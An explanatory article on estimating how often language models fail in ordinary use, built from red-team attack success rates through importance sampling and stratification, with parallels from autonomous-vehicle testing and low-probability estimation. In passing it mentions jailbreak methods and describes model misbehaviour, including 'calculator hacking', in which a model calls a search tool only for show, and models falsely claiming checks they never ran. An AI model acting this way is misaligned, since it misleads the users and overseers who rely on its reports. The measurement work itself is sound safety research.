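# Estimating how often AI models fail in ordinary use from red-team and attack results

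## Attack success rates and natural failure rates

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers by drawing one word fragment at a time from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A model that almost always refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas may occasionally explain it, and a model that almost always describes its own work truthfully may occasionally claim to have run a check that it didn't. Developers want to know how often such failures occur before they release a model. Regulators and customers want to know too, but they usually have less information.

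The usual way to look for failures is red teaming, in which people or other models write inputs meant to make the model misbehave. An input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse is a jailbreak. Red teams summarise their results in an attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the percentage of their aims that they achieved. Most users, though, are not attacking the model and want help with tasks such as writing a letter or editing a spreadsheet. The natural failure rate is the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on an input from ordinary use, when no one is trying to cause it. This rate may be one in a thousand messages or one in a million. A model can have an ASR of 60% and a natural failure rate of one in a million for the same behaviour.

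### What each rate averages

Both rates depend on a simpler quantity, the elicitation probability of a query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines this as the probability that a sampled answer to that query shows a given behaviour. It is written p(x) for an input x, and an evaluator can estimate it by sending x many times and calculating the fraction of answers that show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have elicitation probabilities above 0 but below 1%, including some jailbreaks that look useless because the model refuses nearly every time.

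The natural failure rate is the average elicitation probability over ordinary inputs, each weighted by how often it turns up:

r = Σ q(x) · p(x)

The input distribution q(x) is the probability that a message from ordinary use is x, where x includes everything the model receives, such as earlier turns of the conversation. Suppose that one message in 10,000 asks about mixing two particular medicines, and that the model answers these messages dangerously 1% of the time and never fails on any others. Then r is one in a million. It would also be one in a million if every message had a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Because r is an average, it does not distinguish these two cases, although a developer would fix them quite differently.

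For the attack success rate, an evaluator takes a list of goals (a typical one is to obtain a phishing website), allows up to k attempts at each, and computes

ASR = (goals with at least one success within k attempts) ÷ (all goals)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because the rate is a share of goals, not of attacks. Some authors count single attempts instead, so an ASR means little unless its author states k, the number of attempts per goal, and what the denominator contains.

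This number differs from r for four reasons. The first is that red teams pick inputs because they expect the model to fail on them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the prompts in standard safety evaluations as a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs. An attack set gives heavy weight to inputs for which q(x) is tiny. For a jailbreak that ends in a string of gibberish found by an optimisation program, q(x) is practically zero.

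The number of attempts matters as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and a rival scored 31%. The higher-scoring method drew 392 answers for each goal and counted the goal as achieved if the best one succeeded, while the rival drew only one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per answer becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts also varies in developers' own reports. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), it was 30 per task in an Anthropic evaluation and between 5 and 30 in a Gemini report, depending on the complexity of the challenge. The natural failure rate, by contrast, counts every answer once.

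Jailbreak studies mostly measure whether a model complies with a harmful request, but many natural failures have nothing to do with compliance. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a habit that its developers named calculator hacking, in which the model calls its search tool for show, as if the tool were a calculator. Williams and colleagues measured this behaviour in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from the later GPT-5.4. An ASR for phishing websites would not help estimate that rate. Even when the prompts stay the same, the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 risky prompts. Google's Gemma 3N E4B produced 5,361 failures per 100,000 answers when only harmful answers counted, and 19,504 when failures to refuse counted too. The same change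 raised the figure for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B only from 1,262 to 1,715, but adding incoherent answers raised it to 7,821.

Finally, a person, a classifier or another language model has to judge whether an answer meets the definition. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 answers from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

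Neither rate is therefore a property of the model alone. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that observed harm rates in general depend on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as the model, so changing any of these four changes the rate even for the same model.

### Hostile and ordinary traffic

Real traffic contains attackers as well, which creates a third quantity that is easy to mistake for the natural failure rate. Let a be the share of messages that come from people trying to cause the behaviour. Then

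total deployed rate = (1 − a) × ordinary rate + a × rate under attack

and the natural failure rate is the ordinary rate alone. Some invented numbers show how far the total can drift from it. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, if 5% of hostile messages succeed, and if ordinary messages fail once in a million, the total comes to about 51 failures per million messages. Attackers cause 50 of those. A developer who halved the natural failure rate would barely see the total move.

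The rate under attack in this formula is a rate per message, so an ASR can't be used in its place directly. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Such an attacker adds one failure per 100 messages to the traffic, but a red-team test that allows 90 attempts would give an ASR of about 60%.

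The share a is hard to estimate. It differs between products and changes over time, and intent often does not show in the text, since a novelist and a poisoner can send the same question. Failure rates measured in production therefore tend to be totals that cover both ordinary use and attacks. Williams and colleagues, for example, sampled ChatGPT conversations uniformly from the traffic eligible for their study (which excluded enterprise, API and temporary chats, among others), without separating attackers from ordinary users. How much this matters depends on the behaviour. Hardly anyone sets out to make a model misuse its search tool, so for calculator hacking the total is probably close to the natural rate. For sexual content or advice on violent crime, two of the other behaviours that OpenAI tracks, the gap could be wide. The total is still useful as a ceiling, because the natural rate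 cannot exceed the total divided by (1 − a), which is close to the total when a is small.

### Why counting runs out

The direct way to measure a natural failure rate is naive sampling, which means drawing ordinary inputs, collecting one answer to each, and counting the failures. This works well for common failures, but the count for rare ones is usually zero, which is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it seems.

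If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance equals 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures over a billion messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or a billion in under ten hours.

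*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. It credits Littlewood and Strigini (1993) with observing that showing a failure probability is very small takes very many trials. Doctors faced the same problem with side effects. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites doctors who argued in 1995 for publishing an upper bound on the risk of complications that had not yet occurred, since a count of zero does not show that the risk is zero.

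AI evaluations are small by this standard. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes all of them could still fail on up to 0.57% of similar prompts. This bound doesn't apply to ordinary messages. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests, without any jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model. With one answer per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be up to about 6%. When they drew 100 answers to each request, their language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

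Finding a failure that is ten times rarer takes a sample about ten times larger. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, worked with about 100,000 conversations and note that a behaviour must occur at a rate of roughly 0.003% for a sample of that size to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example. For a behaviour with a rate of one in a million, the same chance requires 3 million conversations. Estimating the rate takes many more. The relative error of a count of m failures is about 1/√m, so to estimate a one-in-a-million rate to within 10%, an evaluator needs around 100 failures, or 100 million conversations, each of which has to be judged.

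These calculations assume that the evaluator knows which failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) drops that assumption and bounds the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. The evaluator recomputes the bound as results come in and can stop testing once it falls below a chosen threshold. The method still requires inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so a bound for ordinary use requires test inputs drawn from ordinary use.

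How much a rare failure matters in deployment depends on whether each occurrence does limited harm or a single one would be a disaster. If each does limited harm, the useful figure is the expected number of failures, which Broadwater calculates as the number of queries times the failure rate. At a rate of one in a million, a billion messages would produce about 1,000 failures. This calculation needs only a stable average rate, although Broadwater says it assumes independent answers. Dependence between answers affects how the failures cluster. For example, a faulty update might produce a month's worth in an afternoon. The rate must also be measured on inputs like those the deployment will receive. Gemma's rate of 5,361 harmful answers per 100,000 would apply to a deployment only if its users sent nothing but risky prompts.

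Where one failure would be too many, the figure to look at is what Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk: the probability that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it equals

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every query carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 queries, 63% over a million and 95% over 3 million. The last figure follows from the rule of three. Evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues observe, so a developer can find no failures in an evaluation and then release a model that is nearly certain to fail at least once within days. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the same research for general readers, gives the example of a jailbreak that looks ineffective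 after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in the real world.

### The appeal of attack data

Attack data seems to avoid the difficulties of sampling ordinary conversations. In an afternoon, a red team can collect more examples of a behaviour than naive sampling would find in millions of conversations, and each example shows what the behaviour looks like and what can trigger it. A red team needs only the model, so it can collect this data before release, whereas production records exist only once the public has started using the model. People outside the developer often have no other data because, as Sheahan and Carroll explain, user conversations are private and laboratories usually cannot share them with academics or safety organisations.

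A low ASR is not good evidence of a low natural failure rate, and attack data provides no factor for scaling a high ASR down to a natural rate. At best, a red-team result gives p(x), or an approximation of it, for a few inputs selected because p(x) is high there. It gives no information about q(x), how common each input is in ordinary use. An evaluator who knew q(x) for those inputs could weight the results accordingly, as in importance sampling, but would have to get q(x) from another source. The weighting would also not account for failures that no attacker thought to look for.

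## Reweighting red-team findings by how common their inputs are

Importance sampling is the standard statistical correction for a sample that comes from the wrong distribution. The evaluator tests inputs from a proposal distribution, in which failures are common, then scales each failure up or down according to how often its input occurs in ordinary use. In principle, a red team's inputs can serve as the proposal distribution.

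### The identity and its requirements

Let g(x) be the probability that a red team's next test uses the input x. The natural failure rate is still r = Σ q(x) · p(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) gives

r = Σ g(x) · p(x) · [q(x) ÷ g(x)]

The right-hand side is an average over inputs as the red team draws them. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x). An evaluator who runs n tests, with one answer each, can therefore estimate r by adding the weights of the tests the model failed and dividing by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, the estimates would average to r.

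The model in the earlier example fails only on questions about mixing two particular medicines. It fails on 1% of these questions, which make up one message in 10,000. Suppose half of a red team's tests are medicine questions, worded as ordinary users word them, and the other half are ordinary messages on other subjects. Each medicine question then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 tests the team can expect 5 failures, all from medicine questions, for a raw failure rate of 0.5%. The weighted estimate is 5 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, which is correct. Naive sampling would need about 5 million messages to collect 5 failures.

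The example works because the evaluator knows q(x) for the tested inputs, knows g(x), and makes sure that every input that can fail has some chance of being tested. The last condition, which statisticians call coverage, requires g(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) · p(x) is. Typical red-team data meets none of these conditions.

Estimating q(x) for an attack prompt is very difficult. Most messages longer than a sentence or two appear in a developer's logs once or never, so counting exact matches gives zero for nearly everything a red team writes. An evaluator could instead train a language model on the logs and use it to calculate each prompt's probability. But this calculation multiplies hundreds of token probabilities, so their errors multiply too. If the model overstates each of 200 token probabilities by 5%, it overstates the prompt's probability by a factor of about 17,000.

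The red team's own distribution is no easier to estimate. Human testers can't say how likely they were to write a particular prompt, and after a refusal they revise it based on the model's reply. If an attack program draws each prompt once from a language model, an evaluator can compute g(x). But many attack programs revise a prompt repeatedly and keep the best version, which changes the distribution in ways that are hard to calculate.

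Poor coverage is a worse problem because more testing of the same kind does not fix it. If no red-teamer ever tries a long conversation with a distressed user, g(x) is zero for all such conversations and their failures never enter the sum. More tests then narrow the error bars around an estimate that is too low. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, search token by token for inputs that produce a rare output, and they expect their importance-sampling estimators to fail when such inputs are hard to find. An evaluator who knows the weights can roughly check coverage by averaging them over all tests, whether the model failed or not. With full coverage, the average over many tests should be close to 1. An average of 0.001 would suggest that the tests represent only about 0.1% of ordinary traffic.

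### Why a few large weights ruin an estimate

Even with full coverage, an unbiased estimate can be useless, because it is correct only on average over many repetitions of the tests and an evaluator gets only one. Suppose that the other messages in the medicine example also fail, once in a million times, so that the true rate is two in a million. These messages make up nearly all traffic but only half of the tests, so each has a weight of about 2. In 1,999 of every 2,000 repetitions, the team's 500 tests of these messages would contain no failure, and the estimate would be around one in a million, half the true rate. In the remaining repetition, one of these tests would fail and add 2 ÷ 1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.2%, a thousand times the true rate.

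The variance of the estimate shows which inputs are to blame. Per test, it equals

Σ q(x) · p(x) · w(x) − r²

so the inputs that inflate it are those that fail, matter in ordinary use and rarely appear in the tests. A set of 100 failures can illustrate how much information this destroys. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, that single failure supplies 91% of the estimate. Dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares gives the effective number of failures, which here is about 1.2. The estimate is then about as uncertain as a count of one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which reweights the failures of a model altered to fail more often, accepts this variance as the price of the method and uses the reweighted figure only to cross-check another estimate.

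A better choice of tests reduces the variance. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study, derives the best proposal distribution for cases where the same input sometimes fails and sometimes doesn't. This distribution, g(x), is proportional to q(x) · √p(x), where q(x) is how common an input is and p(x) is its probability of failing. An input that always fails should therefore get ten times as many tests as an equally common one that fails 1% of the time.

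### Sorting inputs into kinds

Stratification is the practical substitute. Instead of finding the probability of each exact input, the evaluator divides traffic into kinds of input, or strata, and estimates how common each kind is and how often the model fails on it:

r = Σ (share of traffic) × (failure rate within the kind)

The same identity applies to kinds of input as well as single inputs. Each test's weight is then its kind's share of traffic divided by its kind's share of the tests. A developer can estimate the traffic shares by running a classifier over a random sample of logs, without calculating the probability of any particular input.

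Here is an invented example with three kinds of input.

| Kind of input | Share of traffic | Result of testing | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates | 0.0001% | fails 40% of the time | 0.00004% |
| Long distressed conversations | 0.1% | fails 2% of the time | 0.002% |
| Everything else | about 99.9% | 0 failures in 3,000 tests | anywhere from 0 to about 0.1% |

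The jailbreak templates have by far the highest attack success rate but contribute almost nothing to the overall failure rate. The distressed conversations fail a twentieth as often but contribute 50 times as much, because they are a thousand times as common. Most of the jailbreak templates belong to hostile traffic, so a natural failure rate should strictly leave them out, but doing so would lower the sum of the first two rows by only 2%.

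Most of the uncertainty in the overall failure rate comes from the last row. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million messages, whereas the first two rows together account for about 20. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.002% to about fifty times that. Halving the success rate of the jailbreak templates would lower it by only 0.00002 percentage points, which is far too little to notice. The evaluator would need about 150,000 ordinary tests without a failure to bring the upper bound for the last row down to the combined total of the other two.

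The square-root rule has a counterpart for strata, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. It assigns tests to each stratum in proportion to its share of traffic times √(f(1 − f)), where f is the stratum's failure rate. If the model fails on one in 100,000 of all other messages, about 96% of the tests should go to those messages and 4% to the distressed conversations. Out of 10,000 tests, the jailbreak templates would get one or two. A red team looking for weaknesses has good reason to divide its time differently, but its results then provide little information about the stratum that matters most for the natural rate.

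Stratification still depends on some of the same knowledge, because the failure rate for distressed conversations must come from conversations like those that distressed people actually have. If a red team wrote the most harrowing ones it could imagine, the 2% is an attack success rate for that stratum and is probably too high. Even with a fair sample, the rate is uncertain, since 10 failures in 500 tests are compatible with a rate from about 1% to just under 4%. If the classifier misses two-thirds of the distressed conversations, their true share is 0.3% and their contribution triples. When traffic changes, though, the evaluator can put new shares into the formula without repeating the tests, provided that the conversations within each kind have stayed much the same.

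### Learning where to test from weaker agents

Importance sampling has worked well in simulators, where researchers define the distribution of ordinary inputs themselves. Uesato and colleagues tested it in 2018 on two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. One agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The inputs were starting conditions, either the shape of the track or the position of the body's joints, and a computer could generate any number of them from a fixed distribution.

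It was hard to know which starting conditions to test. The humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts after a training run of 300,000, so its own failures were too few to show a pattern. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained a neural network on those versions' records to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition. They then drew starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They ran the final agent on the conditions they kept, counted each failure as 1 divided by the probability of keeping its starting condition, and rescaled the total by the average of that probability over ordinary starting conditions.

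This procedure meets all three requirements fairly easily. The draws come from the ordinary distribution, so the researchers don't need a formula for q(x). They chose the acceptance probabilities themselves, so they know the weights. Coverage holds as long as the predictor never outputs zero for a condition that can fail. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but leaves it unbiased.

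Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 750 runs in the driving test, compared with 11,000 for naive sampling, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. The researchers obtained the true rates by brute force, with 5 million runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

Finding a single failure was much easier than measuring the rate. With the same predictor, the median search found a failure of the driving agent in 5 runs instead of 1,000, and one of the humanoid in 33 runs instead of 110,000, with reported median speed-ups of 198-fold and 3,100-fold. Uesato and colleagues explain that a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate needs a sample of every kind of failure. Red teaming is such a search, so a method that makes red-teamers thousands of times more productive may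 let evaluators estimate the natural failure rate with only tens of times fewer runs, or no fewer.

The simplest search in the study reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It often beat random testing but sometimes found nothing, because an agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on while still failing on others. Lists of published jailbreaks have the same weakness once developers have trained models on them.

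The approach assumes that the final agent fails in roughly the same circumstances as its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues say the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. If the predictor underrates some dangerous starting conditions, the estimate becomes highly variable and, with few tests, is often too low. They took the close agreement between their estimates and the brute-force rates as evidence that this had not happened, since badly undersampled failures would have made the estimates vary widely. An evaluator who can't do 20 million runs can't make that comparison. As a partial safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running naive sampling and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of runs.

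### Crash rates for self-driving cars

The problem is harder for self-driving cars, because the input is everything the surrounding traffic does over a whole journey. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers. Ten times a second, each simulated vehicle takes one of 33 actions (31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side), with probabilities taken from the recordings. A neural network selects when to make one vehicle near the car under test more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

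Each time step of a test has a ratio, the probability of the other vehicles' actions in natural traffic divided by their probability in the altered traffic. The test's weight is the product of these ratios. Multiplying many ratios can make importance sampling unreliable. If an altered driver were twice as likely as a natural one to take each of 100 successive actions, the weight would be about 10⁻³⁰, and slight differences between journeys would produce enormous differences in weight. Feng and colleagues therefore leave nearly all vehicles natural at nearly all times, so most of the ratios are exactly 1. They trained the network only on the moments that could lead to a crash, since the rest of the data mostly adds noise.

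In the researchers' basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one test in 310 in altered traffic and about one in 6.3 million in natural traffic. The raw crash rate in altered traffic, which is equivalent to an attack success rate, was therefore about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, it matched the natural rate within the precision of the experiment, both overall and for each type of crash. The researchers could check this because they had also simulated 234 million natural tests. Their method needed an average of 91,000 tests to reach a 30% margin of error, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in natural traffic.

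Across the other simulated highways, the reduction in testing ranged from about 940-fold to 2,300-fold. The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. They estimated, presumably by calculation, that natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

In one variant of the training, the network collected its training data using its current best strategy for causing crashes. The altered traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low because it no longer represented all the ways the car could crash.

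An overlapping group of researchers has since turned this into a proposed programme of independent safety tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, separate two questions that red-team reports tend to treat as one. One test checks whether a car can handle particular situations, using cases at several levels of difficulty, and gives a pass or a fail. The other runs the car in altered traffic and uses importance weights to estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator they use, explains that the first kind of test can't produce a crash rate because its predefined scenarios don't follow the distribution of natural driving.

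Results for Autoware, an open-source driving system, show how much a failure rate in a specific test scenario can differ from an overall crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that Autoware collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and that it passed only 6 of 14 competency tests. Its estimated crash rate, from about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, was 3 per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers. This crash rate could not have been calculated from the 79% figure.

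All of these figures depend on the simulated traffic being realistic. Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to show how crashes arise, so Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle. They adjusted the chances of different errors until the simulated crash types matched official statistics, using what they call the "simplifying but necessary assumption" that crashes increase in proportion to errors. The adjusted simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. This is a weaker check than it seems, because they adjusted the errors in order to match crash statistics, and the records describe crashes between human drivers, who may react differently to Autoware. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, so their crash rate leaves out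 failures of its vision.

The distribution assumed for ordinary behaviour can by itself change the estimated failure rate. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two models of how drivers deviate from their expected behaviour. A Gaussian model, in which large deviations are extremely rare, consistently underestimated crash risk. A model with a heavier tail gave crash rates consistent with real data. Importance weighting cannot correct this kind of error, because it gives a precise estimate for whatever distribution the evaluator assumes.

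### From driving to open-ended chat

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent for language models. Its ordinary distribution is simple. Each school mathematics problem has slots for names and numbers, which give about 100,000 equally likely versions. Failures clustered on particular values. On a juggling problem, for example, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers tested a batch of versions, shifted the sampling towards the values that appeared in failures, and repeated this ten times. They then mixed in a fixed proportion, at least 10%, of versions drawn from the ordinary distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 10.

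For one problem and one model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), the method needed 156 times fewer tests than naive sampling for an equally precise estimate. Elsewhere the gains ranged from none to about 17-fold. They were smallest where failures were common and spread out, and larger when a failure meant that the majority of several answers was wrong, because voting removes one-off mistakes. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for single answers, which are what a natural failure rate counts. They also did not show that it works for the rarest failures, since they left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure reliably. If the first batch contains no failures, the method has no basis for choosing which inputs to sample more often.

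An ordinary conversation has no list of slots, because it can be about anything and the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Driving researchers can also use the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles to measure danger before a crash happens, and so decide where to concentrate their tests. No comparable measure exists for how close a conversation is to going wrong. Nor does anyone keep a public count of how often chatbots deceive their users, whereas driving researchers can check their simulated traffic against public crash records.

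Some researchers avoid the problem of inputs by fixing the prompt and applying importance sampling to the model's possible answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), for example, uses a less safe version of the model as the proposal. The probabilities of the answers can be computed from the models themselves. This method gives p(x) for one prompt, but q(x) is still unknown.

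A developer with a large store of real conversations could come closer by borrowing the method of Uesato and colleagues. It would sample from the store instead of using a formula for q(x). A classifier that takes little compute, trained on the failures of older models, would screen the conversations, and the new model would answer only those that passed. However, the classifier could miss new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a classifier trained on the failures of earlier models would have had no examples of it and might have screened out nearly every conversation that triggered it. Giving every conversation a minimum chance of selection would fix this in theory, but the new failures would then appear rarely and with very large weights. Williams and colleagues avoid weights by replaying a uniform sample of real conversations. They say the remaining tasks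 are to simulate enough conversations and to recognise the failures among the answers.

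## Estimating rare outputs when the input distribution is known

Red-team results are hard to reweight mainly because evaluators don't know q(x), how common each input is in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, avoided this problem by choosing q(x) themselves. In what they call low-probability estimation, the evaluator is given a model, a formally specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output, and must estimate the probability that the output has the property when that probability is too small for naive sampling to detect.

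### A test with known answers

In their version, the model reads a string of tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) and outputs one more, always the token with the highest score. The same input therefore always gives the same output, and every elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. The "failure" is the appearance of one chosen target token, t. The rate to estimate is the total probability of the inputs that produce it:

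r = Σ q(x), summed over every x for which the model outputs t

The target tokens are harmless stand-ins for failures. The models are small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of Python tokens ending in a colon, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. A fourth strings English words together at random. In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

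To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs from each distribution and counted the outputs. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use about as much compute as 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With that much compute, naive sampling has about a 0.7% chance of producing a one-in-10-million token even once.

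### Searching for inputs that fail

Two of the four estimators use importance sampling, with a proposal distribution g(x) that favours inputs likely to produce the target token.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) needs the probability of every token at every position, and access to the model's gradients. A gradient shows roughly how much the target's score would change if a different token stood at a given position. ITGIS averages these gradients over many inputs, which gives each token v at position i an average effect sᵢ(v). It then makes helpful tokens more likely:

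gᵢ(v) ∝ qᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v) ÷ T)

The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. If one token's effect exceeds another's by 2T, its probability relative to the other increases about sevenfold. A low T produces the target more often but makes the weights more uneven. The inputs in the average come from g, which depends on the average, so the method has to update the two in turn.

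ITGIS fails when tokens matter only in combination. In ARC's example, the target's score is high only if the last two tokens are the same. No single token then looks more promising than any other, so the proposal stays close to the original distribution.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead:

g(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(score of t given x ÷ T)

The evaluator can't draw from this distribution directly, because turning the right-hand side into probabilities would require summing over all possible inputs. MHIS therefore takes a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to g(x) in the long run. The proposal step is adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that generates jailbreaks, so MHIS is close to an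 automated red team that also tracks how likely its inputs were. The formula gives the weights only up to a constant, which the evaluator must also estimate.

A random walk that changes one token at a time can run out of steps before it reaches the inputs that produce the target. If either method finds no such input, its estimate is exactly zero.

### Extrapolating from inputs that don't fail

The other two estimators use what ARC calls activation extrapolation. They run the model on random draws from q(x) rather than searching for failing inputs, fit a distribution to the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output), and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target.

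Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simple baseline, records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score for each input. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and estimates the probability that the gap reaches zero. If the average gap were 20 points and the standard deviation 4, a gap of zero would be 5 standard deviations from the average, with a probability of about one in 3.5 million. (ARC uses a slightly different formula that is close to this one in the tails.) The estimate depends on a tail that nobody has observed. If the true standard deviation were 4.4, the probability would be nearly ten times higher, and if the gaps did not follow a normal distribution, the error could be much larger.

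Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses more of the data. It proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the model's last activations, just before it converts them to token scores, for n random inputs.
2. Rescale these activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally.
3. Find the shortest activation, measured on this scale, that would make the model output t. If activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the likeliest one to do so.
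4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of combinations that would produce t.

The last step turns n samples into n² synthetic ones. With n at 65,536, that makes 4.3 billion, as many as Wu and Hilton used for the true rates. The program sorts the values of a so that it doesn't have to check each combination. The combinations are realistic only if a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. If large values of a always come with values of b that suppress the target, the real model never outputs the target, but some of QLD's combinations do. ARC adds that the method works well only if a and b contribute about equally to the outcome.

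### The ranking and its scoring rule

Wu and Hilton needed an error measure that treats a threefold error in a one-in-a-billion rate like a threefold error in a one-in-100,000 rate. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = (true rate ÷ estimate) − ln(true rate ÷ estimate) − 1

An exact estimate scores 0, a tenfold overestimate 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and the methods often return zero. The researchers therefore replaced each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. Nearly all of naive sampling's estimates are zero, so this adjustment turns nearly all of them into the same constant, b.

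The two input searches, ITGIS and MHIS, performed best, followed by QLD and then GLD, which was barely better than the best constant guess. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the work, reports that ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones. ARC's explanation is that larger models are less linear and respond more to combinations of tokens. The results also varied a good deal between the eight distributions.

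ARC had been more interested in activation extrapolation. In the forum exchange *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, one reply says that "the paper reports a negative result about our agenda", because the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. The reply also calls these first experiments inconclusive.

### Estimates without a failing input

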